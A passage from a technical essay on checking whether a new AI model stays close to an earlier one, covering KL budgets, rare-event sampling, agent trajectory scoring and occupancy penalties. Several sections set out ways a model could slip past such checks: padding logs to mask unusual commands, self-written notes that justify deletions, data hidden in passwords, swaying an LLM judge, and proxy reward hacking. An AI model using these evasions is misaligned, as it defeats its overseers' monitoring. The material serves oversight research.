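A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The authors doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the human writing Mixtral had learned from. The experiment covers only one simple task and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It also leaves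 part of the theory untested, because silence was a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

### Total divergence and the per-token figure

A divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but the agent made one large change early and then followed Mixtral's own predictions, rather than differing slightly at every word.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. If the per-token budget determined behaviour, the teacher should have become more like Mixtral. Instead, it was silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

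Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also concentrates its changes in a few places, as the token substitutions by Zhang, Lu and colleagues showed. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained by different methods. One version's predictions were almost identical to the original model's at more than 83% of positions, and the other's were at more than 98%. On average, the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

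The team then ran the reverse test, in which the trained model answered competition problems but the original model supplied the tokens wherever their predictions differed strongly. For the version with the fewest changes, replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5%, reduced accuracy from 25.5% to the original model's 8%. The original model's tokens mostly looked reasonable in context. Even where the predictions differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time, so a cumulative cut would often leave both choices available.

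A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that a per-token penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could still write well-formed paragraphs and conclude that it should cheat.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from a more cautious imitator, which some of them had developed in earlier work. The imitator keeps a set of candidate models of the person it imitates, all plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any candidate gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. Here is how it would work with three candidate models of a clerk.

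| | Approve | Hold for review | Pay an unknown account | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Candidate B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | |
| Candidate C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |

One round of consensus sampling treats two models in the same way. If the set includes a correct model of the clerk, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerk would. A later model then diverges no more from the clerk than from the imitator, so if it stays within a budget relative to the imitator, it also stays within that budget relative to the clerk. In the example, if candidate C is correct, no finite budget allows a payment to an unknown account.

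With suitable settings, the correct model stays in the set forever with as high a probability as the developer chooses. Requests for help also become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. An ensemble of trained models might approximate the candidates, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. The method also limits how far the later model can surpass people.

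*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose caution comes instead from its model of the world. The agent pursues reward directly nearly all the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could therefore lose far more than it could gain by trying anything new. Whenever its expected future reward drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, which can be a person or another AI model, takes over.

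Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent never causes an event E before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. An earlier model could be the mentor, but the event "an action this model would never take" has a very long description when the model has billions of parameters. The agent is also uncomputable, and it avoids beneficial new events along with harmful ones. They add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

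*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that is trained to give cautious scores and that developers can already use. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the cautious model did better without the penalty. The cautious model may reduce reward hacking, but without the penalty, nothing limits how far a policy moves from the earlier model.

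### When the earlier model is itself the standard

When a rule requires outputs that an earlier model would have produced, the standard is that earlier model, and the examiner can compute its probabilities. A divergence budget measured from the earlier model therefore limits divergence from the standard itself, so the difference between a person and an imitation of that person no longer matters.

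But people trust the earlier model because of its record, which is weak evidence about its rarest behaviour. Even after three million harmless answers, the risk of a harmful one could be close to one in a million, and a budget of 1 nat would allow a later model to raise that risk to 9.5%. In new situations, the earlier model may also give some probability to simple behaviour that nobody has seen from it, as the ideal imitator does. The Mixtral experiment and the result on total variation both apply directly, the former because it measured divergence from Mixtral itself.

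Because this divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, a company that measures each new model only against its immediate predecessor can miss a large total change. Suppose the first model takes a harmful act once in a trillion answers, the second takes it 1% of the time and the third always takes it. The second model is 0.22 nats from the first, and the third is 4.6 nats from the second, so both steps fit within a budget of 5 nats. But the third model is 27.6 nats from the first, which is far over that budget.

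The budget a later model needs depends on how the developer trained it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model, while training on examples can end up arbitrarily far from it. A later model made by reinforcement learning from the earlier one might therefore stay within a modest budget on ordinary tasks without enforcement.

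Two models that a company trained separately may differ much more, even if only in style. If harmless differences in wording add 200 nats of divergence per answer, the budget has to be at least that large for the later model to write in its own way. A later model that copied the earlier model's style could instead use the 200 nats to always take an action that the earlier model takes once in 10⁸⁶ answers.

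## Would enough samples from the earlier model contain it?

Two answers can mean the same thing even though their log-probabilities differ by hundreds of nats because of wording. An examiner can avoid this problem by running the earlier model many times on the same prompt and counting the outputs of the same kind as the one under test. If there is even one, the examiner knows the earlier model can produce such an output and does not have to infer this from probabilities.

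### How many samples it takes

If each sample from the earlier model has probability p(E) of falling in a rare event E, the chance that n samples all miss it is close to e^(−n × p(E)). This chance falls to 5% when n × p(E) is about 3. An event with a probability of one in a million therefore needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about 3 billion tokens for a single prompt.

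By the same arithmetic, if n samples contain no sighting, the examiner can be 95% confident that the event's probability is below 3/n. A thousand samples without a sighting are still consistent with a rate of 0.3%. A single sighting also gives an imprecise estimate. If an event appears once in a million samples, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20 million to one in 210,000. Measuring a rate to within about 10% takes around a hundred sightings.

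Approving whatever appears in n samples sets a threshold near 1/n. Events much more common than that will usually pass, and much rarer ones will usually fail. The examiner has to fix n in advance, because a developer who keeps sampling until a match appears will eventually find one for anything the sampler can produce.

### What counts as a match

No feasible number of samples would contain a long answer word for word, so the examiner has to count occurrences of some broader event, and the choice of event can reverse the result. Suppose a later model writes a patch for a bug, and the earlier model tries to fix the same bug a million times. The counts might look like this.

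| What counts as a match | Matches in a million samples | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same patch, character for character | 0 | below 1 in 330,000 |
| The same edit, ignoring names and comments | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| The same method of repair | 900 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Any patch that passes the tests | 40,000 | 1 in 25 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this choice in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how readily models give instructions for making dangerous substances. They could compute the probability of one specific sentence in a single pass, but that left out the same instruction with its words in another order. The probability of a key word, given the start of the sentence, took just as little compute and was usually higher, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. Counting sampled answers that contained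 the key word anywhere came closest to measuring what they wanted to know, but took the most compute.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the methods used in answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from a version trained further by reinforcement learning. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. Of the trained model's 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

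If a method is missing from 16 base-model answers, we know only that the model uses it less than 17% of the time, so it may still use some of these methods quite often. A fairer standard is how often a seventeenth answer from the base model would use a method not seen in the first 16. The Good–Turing formula estimates this as the number of methods seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If one method per question appears exactly once among the 16 answers, the estimate is 6%, and about half of the 12.7% would come from the base model's own variety.

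*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* defined the event much more narrowly, as the exact sequence of searches, which helps explain why it classed most of the trained model's sequences as novel. It still concluded that training mainly shifted probability among strategies the base model already had.

### Success within k attempts

Much of the debate about which answers an earlier model can produce goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of each that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school problems to the AIME competition, and also tested programming and problems that included pictures. Each model gave between 128 and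 1,024 answers per problem, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

Yue and colleagues report that, given many attempts, the base models solved more problems than the models trained from them on every benchmark, but the results from their own training runs are more mixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms and tested the resulting models on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and on MATH500, an easier set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the base model and by the models trained with two of the algorithms.

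| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms solved slightly more problems than the base model when all had 256 attempts, except when GRPO training continued for longer. On Omni-MATH, three of the six did better than the base model, by at most 0.6 points, or about five problems. Training clearly reduced coverage only when it continued for longer. It matters more for a rule about earlier models that the base model solved far more problems in 256 attempts than any trained model solved in one.

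Lists of individual problems show a similar overlap. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

### Lucky guesses

Matching final answers is a weak test when few answers are possible. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the school problems, the base model reasoned soundly to the correct answer at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25.

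The AIME analysis first excluded problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model produced sound reasoning for five of six hard problems, with one unclear case set aside, and the trained model for four of six. Both models produced sound reasoning for seven of eight picture problems.

This is reasonable evidence that the base model's successes aren't mostly luck, though the AIME sample is tiny. Judging soundness is also harder than it seems. One of the two base-model answers that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Whether the base model "solved" this problem depends on whether the examiner requires the right answer, the right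 equation or correct arithmetic.

### From perplexity to "would have produced"

Counting correct answers doesn't show that the base model reasons as the trained model does. Yue and colleagues therefore took the trained model's 16 answers to each of two AIME problems and measured their perplexity under the base model. The perplexity was low, and from this they inferred that the base model reasons in the same way.

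Small differences per token undermine this inference because they add up over thousands of tokens. Suppose a trained model's 2,000-token answer follows the base model's habits except at 40 tokens. At each of those, it picks a token that has a probability of 10% under the base model, which usually picks one with a probability of 50%. The perplexity rises by about 3%, for instance from 1.30 to 1.34, which would be too small a change to notice among 16 scattered values. Yet the 40 choices together have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the base model, about 10²⁸ times lower than that of its usual choices.

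The base model might still use the same method often, because many other combinations of tokens could express it. We can't determine this from perplexity. The example may also understate how improbable an output can be under the original model. *Sparse but Critical* found that one trained model had overridden even some of the original model's confident predictions, and a single such token can lower the output's probability as much as several of the 10% choices.

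High perplexity is also an unreliable sign of novelty. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* measured the base model's median perplexity on the trained model's successful runs, found 2.79 for the reasoning and 1.94 for the search queries, and concluded that the novelty lay in the reasoning. But reasoning may be harder to predict than a short query, whoever writes it. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) wanted a signal to steer training towards unexplored reasoning. They found that surprisal mostly reflects rare wording, such as unusual numbers or phrases, and preferred entropy, which tends to rise where a solution could branch.

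### The replies

Several later studies support Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found that success within 256 attempts fell below the base model's after about 300 training steps. Learning to solve some problems lowered the probability of correct answers to others, and most of the reinforcement often went to problems the model already solved. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final output distribution but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recovered over 99% of the gains from training using a single direction of change in each weight matrix. These last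 two findings are weak evidence of how often the base model would produce a given long answer, because a small change inside a model can still greatly change that answer's probability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that a fall in the total number of problems solved within 256 attempts can hide new abilities. In its experiments, some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. Some of these changes may be due to chance. An unchanged model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 47% chance of solving it in exactly one of two 256-attempt runs. Chance is a weaker explanation for why the total rose above the base model's on both benchmarks when the researchers trained only on problems where none of eight attempts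 had succeeded. That result is more surprising given the argument in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that such problems offer nothing to reinforce.

Cheng and colleagues found a larger gain on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. On most mathematics benchmarks, the same training lowered success within 1,024 attempts. On one programming benchmark, it rose or fell depending on whether the training data included programming.

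*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training can let a model produce new solutions without teaching it any new step. The probability of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the trained model succeeds 12% of the time. A sample of 1,000 whole solutions from the base model will almost certainly contain no correct one, even though checking the steps individually would show that the base model can produce each of them.

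Controlled experiments suggest that such recombination happens. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), Kong, Liu and colleagues trained models on short sequences of string operations. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve longer sequences and combinations absent from the training data. But *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning carried skills over to a new context only if the pretraining data included that context, though 1% of the data was enough.

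All these studies compare a model with a further-trained version of itself, the case where sampling is most likely to find a match. Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that the Qwen model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that going beyond the base model's range takes other means, such as learning from a stronger model, search or tools. Developers also use these methods, so a new commercial model may produce many outputs that its predecessor would not produce in any practical number of samples.

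### Events too rare to sample

When an event is too rare to wait for, the examiner can sample from a model that produces it more often and correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, and the later model q is an obvious source:

p(E) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)], with the sum over all outputs y in E.

The examiner draws outputs from the later model, weights each output in E by p(y)/q(y) and every other output by zero, and averages the weights. In the three-colour language, E could be the set of twelve-word texts with at least ten blues. The earlier model writes such a text about 5.5 times in a billion, so the examiner would need about 550 million of its texts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The later model, which gives each colour a probability of one third, writes one about every 1,800 texts. A hundred thousand of its texts contain about 54, enough for a fair estimate of E's probability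 under the earlier model.

Long answers are harder because each weight is a product over all the tokens. If the two models differ slightly at every token, a few outputs can have almost all the weight, and the sample may contain none of them. If the later model reaches E by only one of several methods, the estimate will also usually be too low.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) made an early comparison of methods on tiny models with one to four layers. Each method estimated how often a random prompt would make a given token the model's top choice, and could run the model only 65,536 times. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that produced the token, did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and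 extending it into the tail did worse but still beat ordinary sampling. The study tested only single tokens, chosen without randomness, which are far simpler than a method or a plan.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the tail-fitting method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine successive levels, the event's probability is one in a billion. They note that someone auditing a model for catastrophic harm may prefer estimates that err on the high side. An examiner applying a rule about earlier models needs estimates that err on the low side, because an estimate that is too high makes an unfamiliar output look familiar.

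More recent methods work on full answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected their estimates for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a count for one prompt may not hold for a close variant.

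Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained a modified copy of the model to produce the event. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But on GPT-2, they needed a margin of a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) to cover 95% of their estimates in this range. An event estimated at one in 10 million could therefore be as rare as one in 160 million.

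Jones and colleagues instead forecast how likely the unwanted behaviour will be on the worst of many prompts when a developer has tested only a few. They measured the probability of the behaviour for each tested prompt, then fitted a line to the ten highest values. They assumed that the surprisal of the worst case shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is 1.7%.

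Their forecasts for specific harmful outputs were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. The largest test covered a thousandfold increase, and all prompts came from the same source. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment also lose resolution for sufficiently rare events.

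### Passing with a broad event or a lenient judge

A later model's output can be unusual even when it belongs to a common event. Suppose its patch fixes the bug but also sends users' passwords to an outside server. If the event is "passes the tests", the earlier model's 40,000 matches make the patch look ordinary. The likelihood ratio for an event, q(E)/p(E), can also hide the difference, because it averages the ratios for the outputs in the event, and one of those may be very large. If the later model always writes this patch, the ratio for passing the tests is only 25. The ratio for passing the tests and leaking passwords, which the earlier model might do once in 10 million attempts, is 10 million.

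Defining the event more narrowly helps, but a detailed enough description makes any output unique. An examiner who chooses the event after seeing the output can therefore reach either verdict, and so can a developer who lets the later model describe what it did. It is safer to fix a list of relevant features in advance, such as the method, the files changed and the data sent elsewhere. A single sample from the earlier model should match the output on all of them. Checking each feature separately can miss a new combination of familiar parts. For example, the earlier model may sometimes read a password file and sometimes contact a server without ever doing both.

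For most events, another program has to check whether each output matches. Wu and Hilton suggest counting an output as "writes buggy code" if GPT-4 ends its reply with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs. This kind of check will make mistakes, and more of them in a larger sample. If it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the earlier model's outputs as a match, 3,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing a false match, even for something the earlier model would never do.

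The same problem affects searches for harmful answers. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and had a trained judge score them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful rose from 1.6% with a single answer to 74% with all 10,000. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a share of 63%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share was only 17.9%, so the judge can't have erred that often on Olmo's answers, but it could have erred more often on Llama's.

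People can check the few matches that decide a case, as Yue and colleagues did for their hardest problems, but they can't easily correct a judge that the later model has learned to influence. For instance, the later model might add comments that call an unusual patch the standard repair. If sampling does find a genuine match, the developer can release the earlier model's matching output instead of the later model's. This removes anything the later model hid in its own version, but choosing among n samples can still make a rare harm up to n times as likely, as in best-of-N selection.

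## How does the question change for agents that act through tools?

An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its commands, such as reading a file, sending an email or paying an invoice, and returns the results as text. The model reads each result before choosing its next command. An examiner can still have the earlier model attempt the same task many times, but every attempt needs its own copy of the files, accounts and websites involved. Once two attempts differ in a command, they may also face different situations. Computing the earlier model's probabilities takes less work, but the examiner first has to decide whether to score each token, each whole command (a tool call), the change a command makes in the world, or the entire trajectory of commands and results.

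### Leaving out what the agent didn't write

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, describe a trajectory as a series of steps, each with a tool name, the arguments passed to the tool and the observation that comes back. The agent writes the name and the arguments, and its environment supplies the observation. Let aₜ be what the agent writes at step t, oₜ the observation and hₜ everything before that step. The probability of the trajectory under the earlier model is

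p(a₁ | h₁) × e(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × p(a₂ | h₂) × e(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × …,

where e is the environment's probability of returning each observation. Since e is the same whichever model acts, it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Nothing cancels in a perplexity, so the examiner has to leave the observations out of the average.

Suppose an agent writes a 50-token command with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token, and the tool returns a predictable 5,000-token log that averages 0.1 nats per token. The command alone has a perplexity of 7.4, but the command and log together have a perplexity of 1.13. If the examiner scored them together, an agent could hide an unusual command by requesting a long, predictable output.

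The observations still have to stay in the context, because the next command depends on them. This leaves a loophole, since agents influence what they observe. A later model could save a note that the user has approved a deletion, reopen the file ten steps later and confirm the deletion. Given that note, the earlier model would probably do the same. The examiner therefore has to score the note when the agent writes it, and should track which observations contain the agent's own text.

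Many agents also write out their reasoning before each command, and *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this reasoning as a separate part of every step. Scoring the reasoning lets harmless differences in wording affect the score. Leaving it in the context without scoring it creates the same loophole as the note, because deleting a folder is the obvious next step after reasoning that it has to be deleted. The examiner can avoid both problems by removing the later model's reasoning, letting the earlier model reason for itself a few hundred times from the same point, and counting how often it issues a similar command.

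### A harmless password and a dangerous "yes"

Suppose an agent opens an account and types a random password of 16 letters and digits. Each character has 62 possibilities, so the password has a surprisal of 16 × log₂ 62, or about 95 bits. The password is harmless, but no model can assign it a lower surprisal on average, because the characters are random. Later the agent answers "yes" to the prompt "Delete all 40,000 files?" If the earlier model would do this 60% of the time, the answer has a surprisal of 0.74 bits. A surprisal budget large enough for the password would cover 129 such answers.

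The likelihood ratio handles the password correctly, since both models assign it about the same tiny probability. But it doesn't flag the deletion, because a later model that always answers "yes" is only 1.67 times as likely to do so as the earlier one. Both measures show how unusual an action is, so the examiner needs separate information about how much damage the action can do, such as a list of irreversible operations.

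A later model can also hide data in the password. Ninety-five bits can hold two ten-digit account numbers, and encrypted data look as random as a genuine password. If the later model works out the characters in its reasoning and then copies them, both models give the copy a probability near one. A developer can prevent this by having a separate program generate all passwords.

### Many commands with one effect

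Scoring the text of an agent's commands exaggerates harmless differences in habit. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 attempts by AI agents to fix real software problems and sorted the agents' commands into ten kinds of operation. Between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the share of file reads that used "sed -n", a command that prints selected lines, rose from 6.9% to 57.7%. File reads as a share of all actions changed much less, from 32.3% to 27.8%.

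Suppose Opus 4.6 is the earlier model, and each model makes an independent choice of how to read a file each time it reads one. Opus 5 read files about 13 times per task, so its preference for this one command would add about 12 nats of KL divergence per task, enough to shift the odds between the two models by a factor of more than 100,000. The difference in how often the two models read files adds only about 0.2 nats.

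An agent's output also depends on its harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in one harness and 92% in another. An examiner who scores text therefore has to run the earlier and later models in the same harness. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) measures similarity in wording separately from similarity in tool use, because two models can match on one and differ on the other.

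The same command can also have different effects. Deleting a folder called "build" is routine if a program can regenerate its files, but it could also destroy the only copy of someone's results. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) tested web agents that reuse learned procedures and found that pop-ups intercepting the agents' clicks caused more trouble than changes to the pages themselves.

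To score an effect such as the deletion of data, the examiner can pause the agent, copy the state of its environment, sample the earlier model's next command several hundred times and run each sample in a separate copy. The share of samples that delete the same data estimates how likely the earlier model was to do so at that point. If none of 300 samples does, the examiner can be 95% confident that the probability is below 1%. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole task, but it misses delayed effects, such as a job the later model schedules to delete the files next week.

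Badertdinov and Golubev's method takes less compute because it classifies commands by fixed rules without running them. They tested it on 500 commands, comparing its output with labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. It matched 82.4% of these labels for the kind of operation, but only 68.8% for the kind of change made to a file.

Even if every action were labelled correctly, a later model could act very differently from an earlier one under the same label, just as very different texts can fall under the same broad event. For example, "edits a program file" covers both repairing a bug and adding a backdoor. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking how often two successive versions of a system choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or authorising an action. It warns that this measure can't detect changes in content within a type.

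Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the content matters by training detectors to recognise attacked agents from their tool calls. The AUC was 0.64 with only the tool names, the response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, and 0.92 with the text of the arguments and responses. Even with the text, the detector caught just 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as by swapping one file path for another.

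Another weakness of counting tool calls is that one call can contain a whole program. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made 72% of its recognised edits through short Python scripts. A single script can read, change and send hundreds of files, but an examiner who looks only at the tool's name records one ordinary action.

### Situations the earlier model never reaches

Suppose a later model finds a flaw in a login page and gets into a payroll database, something the earlier model would manage once in ten million attempts. The next screen shows a yes-or-no prompt to export all records. Given this history, the earlier model might answer "yes" with 70% probability, so this step would pass if checked alone.

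That 70% is an extrapolation, because the earlier model's good record comes from situations it reached, and it never had administrator access to a payroll database. A step-by-step check is therefore least informative just after the later model does something the earlier model couldn't do. A running likelihood ratio keeps the evidence from the break-in if the examiner started it before that step.

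Abbasi and colleagues found a measurable version of this problem in detectors for hijacked agents. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, detectors that had ranked higher began to rank lower. Their training had never covered these conditions, so it had not determined how they would respond to unseen tools. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely removed the reversal. An examiner can't fix an earlier model this way, because further training would produce a different model without the same record.

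A plan can also be one the earlier model could not have carried out even if each step is ordinary, because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do in a long solution. If the earlier model would choose each of 40 steps a quarter of the time, its chance of taking all of them is about 10⁻²⁴.

### Comparing where policies spend their time

An occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each state of its environment, or takes each action in each state. It therefore covers the consequences of actions as well as the actions themselves. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for a state s and action a as

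μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × Pr(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose a server works until an agent makes a mistake that permanently breaks it. At each step, the earlier model makes this mistake with probability 1% and the later model with probability 2%. While the server works, the KL divergence between the two models' action probabilities is only 0.004 nats per step. But with γ at 0.99, the server is broken for about half of the earlier model's weighted time and two thirds of the later model's. If both error rates and 1 − γ are ten times smaller, this divergence also becomes about ten times smaller, while the shares of time hardly change.

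Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a general result about training with a penalty on the average difference between two policies' actions. For any standard divergence used in the penalty, there is an environment in which a policy improves its penalised score but does worse on the true objective. This is partly because the penalty uses an average. If a run with this server has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the total KL divergence is about 0.13 nats, which a limit on the total would at least include.

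They propose penalising the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures instead. This is the ratio of the later model's occupancy measure to the earlier model's, averaged over the later model's visits, minus 1. Like the Rényi divergence of order 2, it penalises visits to states the earlier model rarely reached far more heavily than KL divergence does. If the earlier model is in some state a trillionth of the time and the later model is there 1% of the time, that state adds 0.23 to the KL sum and about 100 million to the chi-squared divergence.

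Their main theorem concerns a proxy reward, a score that developers use because they can't measure what they really want. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the base policy's visits, and measure all gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 4 and a proxy gain of 2, the true reward rises by at least 1. The theorem requires the new policy to do only things the base policy sometimes does.

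### What the penalties did in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings where training on a flawed proxy had gone wrong. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the policy's cars raised it by blocking motorway on-ramps, which left other drivers stuck. The proxy for managing a pandemic ignored political consequences, and the proxy for giving insulin to simulated diabetics emphasised the price of insulin. A robot in a small grid world earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant appeared to be watered. In the chat setting, the proxy was a small reward model used in place of a larger one.

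The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
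| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as for actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as for actions |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

The difference was largest for insulin. Policies whose actions stayed close to the base policy's gave slightly less insulin each time, and the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Action penalties brought no improvement over the base policy, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In traffic, the occupancy penalties were only slightly better. For chat, the two kinds of penalty are identical, because a single reply never changes the situation the model faces next.

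These results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the best strength using the true reward, which a developer would not have. Occupancy penalties did work over a wider range of strengths, though. A variant that counted only states did best in the pandemic task, but its KL version gave very different results from run to run in the traffic task.

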